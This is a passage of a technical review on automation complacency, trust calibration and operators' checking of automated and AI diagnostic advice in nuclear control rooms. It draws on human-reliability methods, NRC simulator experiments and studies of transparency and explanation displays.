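*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains automation complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation watched the engine readings. They missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When they had only the engine readings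 to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

On this account, complacency begins when people reasonably shift their attention to tasks that need it more, because each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Complacency should therefore be worst when a crew is busy, for example after a reactor trip. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, failed because they had too little to do, so a measure that relieves boredom might not help an overloaded crew.

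A heavy workload can also make people rely less on automation. Bainbridge quotes an older study by Sinaiko in which people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. People under pressure may rely on whichever they trust more, the machine or themselves.

In a widely used 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust calibration is the match between that attitude and the system's actual reliability. People tend to misuse a system they trust more than it deserves, and tend not to use one they trust too little.

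A single overall level of trust is too crude to guide how closely an operator checks a program. Suppose a diagnostic program is right about 99 in 100 pump faults but only 60 in 100 instrument faults. If pump faults are much more common, the program may be right 95 per cent of the time overall, and an operator who trusts it to that extent seems well calibrated. But he will check too little on instrument faults and perhaps too much on pump faults. Lee and See used "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust follows such differences in capability.

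Trust questionnaires also cannot measure whether people used good advice and rejected bad advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behavior. They point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

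How often people agree with the system is also a poor measure. Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, 95 of them right, and an operator accepts 95. The agreement rate is 95 per cent whether he rejected exactly the five wrong ones, which would be perfect performance, or rejected five right ones and accepted every error.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

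The hypothesis combines several of the mechanisms above. As automation takes over more of a task, people have less work, practise less and have fewer reasons to look at the underlying data, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. Linda Onnasch and colleagues' (2014) meta-analysis of 18 experiments broadly supported this pattern. The losses seemed most likely once automation moved from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. COSS did both, identifying a fault and selecting the procedure.

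Average performance can hide the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew needs 10 minutes to diagnose a fault unaided, 4 minutes with correct advice and 30 minutes with wrong advice, because it must first recognise the error. If the advice is wrong once in 20 times, the average is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 30 = 5.3 minutes, just over half the unaided time. But if the crew has only 20 minutes before the reactor trips, the aided crew fails in 5 per cent of cases, while the unaided crew always finishes in time.

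The hypothesis does not imply that plants should avoid automation. If the unaided crew had often needed more than 20 minutes, the same program could have reduced the number of failures. Most of the supporting experiments used short, simplified tasks, often with students. A licensed crew with procedures, alarms and colleagues may recover much better.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. Nobody can look at everything at once, so a sensible operator looks less often at sources that rarely show anything new. Even a sensible operator will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable system fails. A researcher must establish how often the operator should have looked before calling him complacent.

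Suppose an operator compares a program's output with the plant readings every 30 minutes, and a certain type of fault must be caught within 10 minutes. If these faults begin at random times, the operator will miss two in three on average, even without skipping a check. The schedule causes these misses, so the question is whether the schedule was right.

A simple inspection model gives one answer. Let each check cost c in time and attention, let the program miss faults at an average rate of λ per minute, and let every minute of an undetected fault cost L. With checks T minutes apart, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

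c/T + λLT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/(λL)). If the program improves until it misses only a hundredth as many faults, the best interval becomes ten times as long. An operator who went from checking every half hour to checking every five hours might look complacent, though he would only have followed the program's record. But the result also depends on L. If an undetected fault costs a hundred times as much, the best interval is back at half an hour. In a nuclear plant some costs are so large that frequent checks of a very reliable system can be justified.

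The best monitoring strategy depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this standard, but became more efficient over time. This does not fit the idea that growing complacency caused their poor monitoring.

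Complacency here means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants, a definition that already incorporates Moray and Inagaki's point. This definition is harder to apply than the everyday one because it requires a figure for reliability and a judgement about how much checking that figure warrants, and a plant may have neither for a new AI tool.

### Does the word explain anything?

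Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They used complacency as an example of a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like an explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no observation can refute these models and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

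The criticism that complacency is a circular explanation is easiest to see in an accident investigation. Suppose an operator misses a failed sensor and the investigators blame complacency. Their only evidence that he was complacent is that he missed the failure. Had he caught it, they would have called him vigilant, so no outcome could have counted against their explanation. Blaming complacency can also lead them to recommend only that operators pay more attention, which will not prevent the next crew from missing the failure if the real cause was a display that hid the sensor's status.

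Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers concentrate more on what people do and less on uncertain inferences about their state of mind. Their later paper, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), applies Bainbridge's idea of irony to their own field. Human factors specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt them to the situation.

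Defenders of related concepts, including trust and situation awareness, reply that researchers have measured them in many experiments. This is a good answer for experiments, because a researcher who controls the reliability of the automation and records where people look can find that they checked enough. An investigator who has only the outcome of one event lacks the evidence to do this, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to many uses of "complacency" in accident reports.

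### How to measure it

To meet both objections, researchers would need to start measuring before anything failed. They would first establish how reliable the program is for each type of fault and how often operators should check it, given their other duties. They would then use eye tracking or a log of opened screens to record which readings operators consult before accepting a recommendation. Operators who consult the readings less often than the schedule requires would count as complacent, whether or not they miss anything.

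The test would also need cases with correct, wrong and missing advice, and a comparison group of crews working without the program. If those crews also fail to find the fault, the cause is probably inadequate plant readings rather than the automation. Recording the acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately would avoid the problem with the agreement rate.

In most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice and could then change it. This order shows clearly whether the advice influenced them. But a control room program would more likely display its diagnosis at once, and people who have not yet formed a view may be easier to mislead. Another limitation is that 20 of the studies used novices.

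Rare failures are hard to study even with the right participants, because each crew can meet its first wrong diagnosis only once and will be on its guard afterwards. If ten crews all caught that first error, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, all ten crews would still catch the error about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

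### What a dependent check is worth

Complacency matters for safety because plants rely on second checks. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI system's recommendations are wrong, and a person who checks them misses 1 per cent of the errors. If the check is independent, 0.05 per cent of all recommendations (0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005) are wrong and still get through. But a complacent checker is more likely to accept an error because it came from the AI, so the check is no longer independent and more errors get through.

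Human reliability analysis, a group of methods for estimating how likely people are to err in a task, has long had a way to deal with this. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described it in THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which the NRC published in 1983 as NUREG/CR-1278. THERP distinguishes five levels of dependence between one task and the next. In the formulas below, N is the probability that a checker working independently would miss an error, here 0.01.

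| Dependence | Probability that the checker misses an error | With N = 0.01 | Wrong advice that passes, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.05% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.8% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 2.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

The formula for high dependence assumes that the checker repeats the error half the time and works independently the other half, so about 50 times as many errors pass as with an independent check.

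A more skilful checker would hardly help, because under high dependence, lowering N from 1 to 0.1 per cent would reduce the probability of a miss only from 50.5 to about 50 per cent. Reducing dependence from high to low would cut the errors that pass by a factor of more than eight. The starting figure of 1 per cent is also optimistic, since THERP's estimate for a routine check of another person's work, with written materials available, is 10 per cent.

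A better AI can even let more errors through if people check it less. With an error rate of 5 per cent and low dependence, the checkers miss an error in 0.3 per cent of cases. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent but the checkers grow so used to it that dependence becomes high, the share of missed errors rises to 0.01 × 0.505, or about 0.5 per cent of cases.

Analysts who use THERP choose a level of dependence based partly on how close the two tasks are in time and place and how similar they are. An operator who reads the AI's diagnosis and then looks only at the readings it has highlighted would seem closer to high dependence than one who first forms his own view from the panels. But Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for human tasks and chose the values largely by judgement. Applying them to a person checking an AI is only illustrative, and the percentages are not estimates for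 any real system.

Newer methods treat dependence in more detail. Under the NRC's 2021 IDHEAS-DEP guidance, analysts work out how one human failure changes the conditions for the next task, such as by leaving operators less time or a misleading picture of the plant. This method also deals with a sequence of human failures, as the older ones do. Mascherona and colleagues come closer to AI by analyzing the hazards that arise when control passes between a person and a machine. They describe operators who do not watch for signs that they should take over, or who take over before they understand the state of the plant, and they name both too much and too little trust among the causes. They identify ways a human check could fail but do not assign probabilities to them.

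## Do operators become complacent in nuclear simulator experiments?

The main nuclear simulator experiments on automation have not shown that operators become complacent, but they are weak tests of this. Complacency means checking too little, but the researchers mostly measured how fast and accurately people worked, how busy they felt, how much they trusted the automation and how well they knew the state of the plant. Two experiments for the NRC come closest to testing for complacency because their automation sometimes gave wrong output, though their participants were students.

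### Licensed crews and the lumberjack hypothesis

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack hypothesis, which predicts that more automation lowers workload but also reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. Situation awareness means knowing the plant's present state, what it means and how it is likely to develop. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, with more or less automation, in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant.

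Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness actually rose as the automation did more. They did not observe the predicted effects on workload or on performance during failures. They cautioned designers about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

The missing effects are weaker evidence than the rise in situation awareness. Licensed crews are hard to recruit, so experiments tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. For example, if ten crews each worked at two levels of automation, and more automation worsened their performance by half a standard deviation, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about 29 per cent of the time. A small sample is a less likely explanation for the rise in situation awareness, because it would hide a real fall more often than it would turn one into a clear rise.

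Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude. Onnasch had led the meta-analysis that supports the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning answered their critics' five points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

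The workload result can support either side. If the crews' workload did not fall, they may have handed over too little work to be caught unprepared by a failure, and the experiment would then be weak evidence about automation that takes over more. But the hypothesis also predicted that workload would fall. If it does not fall when licensed crews do realistic work, the hypothesis does not describe control rooms well, even if it holds in the laboratory.

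Jamieson and Skraaning came to their doubts over several studies. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists experiments from 1997 onwards on trust, types of automation, automated procedures and teamwork, most of them in the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also question whether scales of automation help designers of highly automated systems at all. A designer can accept their evidence that more automation need not reduce a crew's situation awareness without sharing their broader doubt.

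### Experiment 6: consent or exception

The NRC runs a Human Performance Test Facility to collect data on control room tasks under controlled conditions. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments from its site at the University of Central Florida. Experiment 6 compared two levels of automation, management by consent and management by exception. The researchers recruited 45 students with no experience of nuclear control systems and asked each to work through the same emergency at both levels, in a balanced order.

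The experiment simulated a loss of all alternating current power at a generic pressurised water reactor. The researchers removed the simulator's physics model so that every participant would face the same events. Each participant played one reactor operator, and two researchers played the rest of the crew from a script.

The procedure had 25 steps. Participants found an instrument or control and checked its state in 17 steps, watched an instrument for a change in four, and opened or shut something in the other four. They also had to watch a group of twelve gauges throughout and tap the label of any that fell below 20 per cent, which happened ten times in each run. The automation supported all 25 steps and gave wrong output on two of the checking steps. The researchers had told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

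| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 8.76 s | 7.31 s |
| Response time, checking steps | 6.07 s | 4.66 s |
| Feeling of time pressure, out of 100 | 19.14 | 28.06 |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 22.21 | 25.43 |
| Share of gauge events noticed | 58.86% | 65.14% |

The differences in average response time and time pressure were statistically significant, but those in overall workload and gauge events noticed were not. Participants saved about a second and a half per response under management by exception, or well under a minute over the whole procedure. Watkins and colleagues suggest that participants felt more time pressure because they had to track how long they had to stop the automation. Participants also rated their workload slightly higher under management by exception on a five-point scale used during the run.

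The gauge figures come from *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, a journal article on the same experiment that differs from the NRC report in places. In the article, participants responded significantly faster to the gauges under management by exception (10.06 seconds against 12.49), but the NRC report treats this difference as not significant. The article also says participants worked individually, not in a crew of three.

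The physiological results are hard to interpret. Theta activity, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical signals, rose more under management by exception, which Watkins and colleagues take as a sign of higher workload. In Experiment 7, they interpret an increase in theta activity as a sign of low alertness. Research supports both interpretations, but theta activity alone cannot show whether a participant was working hard or becoming drowsy.

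Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels, and the researchers found little evidence that management by exception made participants complacent. But they measured performance on the procedure only by response time. They do not report how many participants caught the two wrong outputs, which is necessary to test for complacency. A participant who responds in 4.66 seconds may have checked the right instrument efficiently or not checked it at all.

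### Experiment 7: six wrong outputs in 45 steps

Experiment 7 measured accuracy as well as speed. Its 31 participants were again students without control room experience, and it used management by consent throughout. The researchers kept the 25 emergency steps and added 20 in which the participant changed the reactor's power to follow demand from the grid. The automation was wrong on six of the 45 steps in each run, so its reliability was about 87 per cent, which Watkins and colleagues describe as close to 90.

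How participants checked the automation depended on the type of step. On a checking step, the automation gave its result after ten seconds, and the participant compared it with the instrument. On a detection step, the participant watched one gauge for five minutes, and the automation gave its result ten seconds later. On a power change, the automation proposed a rate, and the participant had to reject any rate above 50 megawatts per minute. On a response step, the automation acted if the participant had not done so within ten seconds. This last arrangement is close to management by exception, although the researchers describe the whole experiment as management by consent.

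| Type of step | Steps | Wrong outputs | Accuracy | Reported "automation dependence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 17 | 2 | 94.42% | 94.42% |
| Detection | 4 | 1 | 83.19% | 46.55% |
| Response | 4 | 1 | 92.24% | 74.14% |
| Power change | 20 | 2 | 97.33% | 97.33% |

Participants did worst on detection, where they missed about one change in six. An earlier study at the same facility found that people's detection declined within five minutes of watching a gauge. Watkins and colleagues do not describe the low accuracy here as such a decline, because the task was relatively short. The high accuracy on power changes is less impressive than it looks, because participants used the same panel 20 times and compared one displayed number with a fixed limit.

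The gauges were a greater problem. Participants noticed only 58.10 per cent of the events, although they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. Evidently, people whose main task is easy do not always use their spare attention to watch something else. Watkins and colleagues see the results as a warning for advanced reactors, in which one operator may have to monitor several units.

But the missed gauge events are not evidence of complacency. No automation watched the gauges, so participants could not have been relying on it. The experiment also had no group that worked without automation, and such a group might have missed just as many. Participants who did worse on the gauges also tended to do worse on the procedure, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had neglected the gauges to check the automation more carefully. This may only mean that some participants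 were more capable or more motivated than others, which could hide a trade-off between the two tasks within each person.

The researchers also tried to vary the workload. In one run the automation put a box around the exact instrument the participant needed, and in the other it marked a larger area containing the instrument. Mental demand rose from about 24 to 31 out of 100 when participants had to search, but overall workload hardly changed (17.11 against 17.40), so even the "high workload" condition was easy. If complacency sets in mainly when manual tasks compete with the automation for attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, this experiment did not create the conditions for it.

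### What the dependence score measures

Watkins and colleagues define automation dependence as the percentage of steps on which the participant followed the automation's recommendation. That would be a useful measure, particularly if they had reported it separately for right and wrong output. But the formula they print for checking steps is

(correct hits + correct rejections) / 17 × 100%

A correct hit is a step where the participant agreed with correct output, and a correct rejection is a step where the participant rejected wrong output. Participants who reject the automation's output have not followed it, so the formula gives the share of right answers, not how often participants followed the automation. The formula for power changes is the same, with 20 steps. This is why accuracy and dependence are identical for both types of step in the table above.

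The error reverses the meaning of the score. Consider two participants on the 17 checking steps, two of which have wrong output.

| Participant | Steps on which he or she followed the automation | Score under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 15 right outputs and rejects the two wrong ones | 88% | 100% |
| Approves all 17 without looking | 100% | 88% |

A participant who checks perfectly appears more dependent on the automation than one who approves everything. The reported dependence of 94 and 97 per cent therefore cannot show that participants relied heavily on the automation, although Watkins and colleagues interpret it that way.

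The accuracy figures limit how complacent the participants can have been. On checking steps, accuracy was 94.42 per cent, so the average participant judged 16.05 of the 17 correctly. Only 15 of the 17 outputs were correct, so participants must have rejected an average of at least 1.05 of the two wrong ones, or about 53 per cent. The same reasoning gives at least 73 per cent for power changes. The true rates are higher if participants sometimes rejected correct output. As a group, the students did not approve everything the automation proposed, but they may have let through up to 47 per cent of the wrong outputs on checking steps.

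The researchers recorded correct rejections as a separate measure, so they could have reported the catch rate, but they give only its correlations with questionnaire scores. In one of the two runs, participants who expected automation to be nearly perfect tended to accept more of the excessive power rates (a correlation of 0.47), which would fit complacency. In the other run, the correlation was close to zero. Both results come from a table of 180 correlations, about nine of which would look significant by chance even if no real relationships existed.

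For detection and response steps, the dependence score counts only the correct answers that participants gave through the procedure software, not those they gave directly on the panel. Participants therefore score low both when they miss a change and when they spot it on the gauge before the automation gives its result. Watkins and colleagues suggest that participants may have detected changes poorly because they relied too little on the automation. The score cannot support this explanation, because poor detection itself lowers the score.

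In the detection steps, participants gave more of their correct answers through the software when the automation marked only a larger area (51.72 per cent of steps) than when it marked the exact instrument (41.38 per cent). They may have relied on the automation more when the gauge was harder to find. This result deserves a follow-up, but with four detection steps in each run, the difference is less than half a step per participant.

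### Did the failures reduce trust?

Watkins and colleagues expected automation failures to reduce trust, especially at higher workload. They found no significant difference in trust between the two runs and concluded that occasional failures had little effect on it in the short term. But the automation failed six times in each run, so the comparison shows only that trust did not differ significantly with how precisely the automation marked the instruments. Measuring the effect of failures would have required a run without any, or trust ratings from just before and just after a failure, but participants rated their trust only at the end of each run.

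The researchers also conclude that participants trusted the automation too little. In Experiment 6, the average trust score was in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84, which they consider low for a highly reliable system. But no rule converts a questionnaire score into a level of reliability, so the right score for automation that is correct 90 per cent of the time is unknown. One of the twelve statements on the questionnaire is "I am familiar with the system", and a student in a first session could hardly agree strongly with that. Only moderate trust is also reasonable in an emergency when a program is wrong on one step in seven or eight, as in Experiment 7.

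Older studies suggest that even people who know the work can misjudge how much to trust automation. Watkins and colleagues cite a 1999 Halden study by Tasset and colleagues in which operators trusted the automation less when it was more efficient. They also cite a 2004 paper by Skjerve and Skraaning that raised doubts about how reliably operators judge whether automation deserves trust. Complacency alone doesn't explain either finding. An operator who distrusts a more efficient system will check it more than necessary and may have less time for the rest of the plant.

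### Computer-based procedures and situation awareness

Several experiments have tested procedure software that helps its users but leaves all decisions to them. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects to handle a simulated steam generator tube rupture. In this accident, a tube breaks and reactor coolant leaks into the steam side of the plant, where it can escape to the environment through a relief valve. None of the students had operated a plant, but each had three hours of training and at least three practice runs.

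Each student handled the accident with three kinds of procedure, in random order. One was on paper, and another showed the same pages on a screen with links between them. The third, a computer-based procedure, also automatically showed the readings and equipment needed for the current step. All three left the decisions and actions to the student, so they belong near the bottom of the NRC's five-level scale of automation.

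Once in each run, the researchers froze the simulation at a random moment and spent three minutes asking the student what the plant was doing, what this meant and what would happen next. With the computer-based procedure, students scored about 19 percentage points lower than with paper on questions about the plant's present state, and about 18 points lower on questions about its future state. Their understanding of what they had noticed was about the same with all three procedures. With the computer-based procedure, they also reported less mental workload and scored 21.9 points higher on the researchers' performance scale.

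Qing and colleagues think that students looked less at the other three screens because the procedure screen gave them what they needed. Some of the licensed operators who tried COSS in Idaho had feared this. An operator can safely ignore much of the plant and follow the steps if the tube rupture is the only fault, but if a pump fails at the same time and the procedure screen does not show it, the operator may notice too late.

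Qing and colleagues describe no run in which the software displayed a wrong reading or left out an important one. Their results agree with what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts for normal operation, that performance improves while workload and situation awareness fall, but they do not show whether the students would have done worse if the software had failed.

These results also conflict with Jamieson and Skraaning's finding that situation awareness rises with automation. The difference may be due to who took part, since a student working alone has nobody to watch the other screens, whereas members of a licensed crew divide the plant between them and report what they see. But the experiments also used different automation and tasks. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to test single operators and full crews on the same procedures.

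Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, divided the operator's reasoning into stages, from noticing a change to acting on it, and compared schemes that automate different amounts of it. In a simulated steam generator control task, the schemes they call consensual operation and high automation had the best combined effectiveness. This supports treating management by consent as a serious option and not only as a cautious compromise. But a scheme that does very well in normal operation can have a high combined score even if it does badly in rare failures, so a plant would also need to know how each scheme performs when the automation is wrong.

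Other results in the nuclear literature vary with the task, according to the review by Watkins and colleagues. Jou and colleagues found in 2009 that automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not when operators reset alarms. In a 2006 experiment by Huang and colleagues, automatic alarm reset was faster and took less effort than manual reset, yet experienced operators still preferred to reset alarms by hand. A plant therefore cannot assume that a workload figure from one task holds for another.

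### From scripted automation to AI advice

In the NRC experiments, the researchers chose in advance which steps the automation would get wrong, so all participants faced the same errors and could be compared fairly. But the errors were also easy to recognise. For example, on a checking step, the automation might report that a valve was shut when it was open, and anyone who found the valve on the panel could see the mistake.

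A wrong diagnosis from an AI system can take much more work to discover. In the Idaho letdown leak, for example, low flow was consistent with both a broken and a blocked line, so an operator given the wrong cause would have to think of the other and find a reading that distinguishes them. A language model may also give a fluent argument for its answer, whereas the scripted automation gave only a verdict. The students' catch rate is therefore probably higher than it would be for wrong diagnoses.

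Licensed operators might do considerably better than students because they know what else could cause the symptoms. Watkins and colleagues defend using students because earlier work at the facility found that students and former operators had similar workload on simple, rule-based tasks. They acknowledge that nobody at the facility has tested whether this also holds for trust. Experience could reduce complacency by helping operators recognise bad advice, but it could also increase it by giving them a long record of good advice to rely on.

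The short sessions are a more serious limitation. Participants in Experiment 7 met six errors in a single run, and the researchers had warned them to expect some. An operator who works with a good AI system might go for months without seeing one. If the system were wrong once in 1,000 steps, only about 4 per cent of 45-step runs would contain an error, and an operator would need about 133 runs on average to meet six. If complacency grows through a long series of checks that find nothing wrong, a single session with frequent errors is a very poor way to look for it.

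Scripted errors also do not include unnecessary advice. In a fixed procedure, the automation comments on a step that the operator has to do anyway. An AI adviser can recommend an action when the right response is to do nothing, as the language models in the simulated chemical plant often did. Many such recommendations might make operators suspicious rather than complacent, and neither NRC experiment could have detected that.

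A real crew could change the results again. The two researchers who played the other crew members followed a script, so they could not object when a participant made a mistake. In a control room, a supervisor might question a diagnosis that the operator had accepted. But a supervisor who sees the same AI diagnosis may accept it for the same reason.

Some of the findings should apply to AI advice, because they concern the operator's attention more than the technology. A screen that gathers everything needed for the current step can draw attention away from the rest of the plant, whether fixed rules or a language model determines what it shows. Management by exception puts the operator under a time limit in either case, and a good explanation from an AI system would take up some of that time. In Experiment 7, participants had ten seconds to look for themselves before the automation gave its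 verdict on a checking step. They took about 17 seconds on average to respond correctly, so they usually answered after the verdict. An AI system that displays its diagnosis at once would remove the time to look first.

Watkins and colleagues plan further experiments with longer monitoring periods. They also call for replicating the main findings with experienced operators and studying how trust develops over extended use. They leave how operators work with AI to future research.

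## Which design measures help operators catch wrong advice?

Of the design measures, transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why, has the best evidence from licensed nuclear crews. It helped them with simple automatic devices but not with automation that carried out procedures. Three other measures have been tested mainly with students and in other professions, such as medicine: explaining the advice, displaying the system's confidence, and asking for the operator's judgement before showing the advice. Some of these measures make people faster and more trusting without helping them reject wrong advice.

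### Showing what the automation is doing

A control room contains many small automatic devices, such as an interlock that stops a pump from starting until a valve is open. If the display shows only that the pump has not started, the operator may suspect the motor. Showing the interlock and the closed valve as well lets the operator see the reason at once.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two, displays showed how interlocks, controllers and other automation of single components worked, and the crews performed better. In the third, automation took over the steps of a procedure and dedicated displays showed its activity, but these benefits did not appear.

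This may be because an interlock has only a few conditions, and the crew can see at a glance which one is not met, whereas a display of procedure automation gives them a long sequence to follow. The third experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit. An AI adviser has more in common with procedure automation than with an interlock, so designers should not assume that transparency will help with AI.

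Some engineers use "transparency" in nearly the opposite sense, for automation so unobtrusive that people see through it to the task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a loss of grip silently and which drivers hardly need to know exists.

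The report's example of hidden automation that failed is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. It added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like older models. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots changing to the new model. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots struggled against the automation with no explanation of it in the cockpit, and both aircraft crashed.

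Skraaning and colleagues do not rule out hiding automation from operators. They suggest that MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. A 2009 experiment in the Halden simulator laboratory also found that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. As a compromise, Skraaning and colleagues propose "translucent" automation, which gives operators a simplified reason for its actions instead of its full workings, but they found no established method for designing it.

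In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues considered the research on transparency, nearly all of it from military command and control, too inconsistent to guide design. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

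### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. The display always showed how the program weighed criteria such as fuel and travel time, and on half the missions it also showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores. The results below are for the students who received no information about the program's confidence.

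| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.92 s | 10.67 s |

The fuller display helped students accept right advice but hardly helped them reject wrong advice, although it contained the evidence they needed. For instance, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. If a plant's program made 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right, and operators responded at the students' rates, the fuller display would lead them to accept 57 more right recommendations but reject only 0.5 more wrong ones, on average.

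Without the program, the students chose correctly on 84 per cent of their practice missions. When they used the program, they chose correctly on about 82 per cent of missions with the basic display and 86.5 per cent with the fuller one. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and they came first, but it suggests that the program was of little use without an explanation.

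Results from other fields are mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to accept right suggestions but less likely to reject wrong ones. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding analysis by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, thirty people who diagnosed anomalies with an AI system made more correct diagnoses when it explained its recommendations, but this does not show whether they rejected more wrong advice or only accepted more right advice.

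*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found very reassuring.

Whether an explanation helps operators catch wrong advice probably depends largely on whether it contains something they can check. For example, a system that reports a broken pipe could list the readings that a break should have changed, so that the operator can test the claim. A fluent argument alone may persuade the operator whether or not the pipe is broken. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Andreas Bye (2026) of the Halden project doubts that anyone can formally explain an AI system's inner workings to its users, but thinks it may be possible to show them the reasons for a conclusion.

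### One wrong diagnosis, shown in two ways

Suppose a diagnostic program wrongly reports a leak in the letdown line. The flow meter reads 60 gallons a minute instead of the normal 75, but only because the meter has failed.

The simplest display would be a single line: "Letdown line leak, 92%. Isolate letdown." An operator checking this will probably look at the letdown flow. The meter reads low, which seems to confirm the leak, but the program based its diagnosis on the same meter. If there is no leak and the operator isolates the line, the plant stops cleaning its coolant unnecessarily and the crew must rebalance the flow into the reactor.

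A fuller display could compare the diagnosis with other readings, such as the level in the holding tank. The cleaned coolant normally returns to this tank, and pumps then send it back to the reactor. A leak of 15 gallons a minute would leave the tank 150 gallons short after ten minutes. If each percentage point of tank level represents 20 gallons, the level should fall by 7.5 points, unless automatic make-up has refilled the tank.

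| Reading | Expected after ten minutes of leaking | Actual reading | Fits a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letdown flow | Below 75 gallons a minute | 60 gallons a minute | Yes |
| Holding tank level | Down 7.5 points | Steady | No |
| Water in the room's drain sump | Rising | Steady | No |
| Radiation in the room | Raised | Normal | No |

The tank level alone is strong evidence against the leak. Suppose that a leak and a failed meter are the only possibilities, and that the program's 92 per cent is accurate but takes no account of the tank. If the tank would appear steady in 1 per cent of real leaks, perhaps because its gauge had stuck, and in 95 per cent of meter failures, then the odds of a leak become

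(0.92 / 0.08) × (0.01 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

The probability of a leak therefore falls from 92 to about 11 per cent. Operators need to see the tank level next to the diagnosis, although they do not need to do this calculation themselves.

Not every explanation would show this contradiction. Many methods for explaining a neural network rank the inputs that contributed most to its answer. Here they would put the letdown flow at the top and might omit the tank level because it had little effect on the answer. To display contradictions, designers must do considerable engineering work in advance to determine how each fault should affect each reading. The extra rows also take up space and take time to read. Displaying the contradictions first could reduce that burden.

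### Showing how sure the program is

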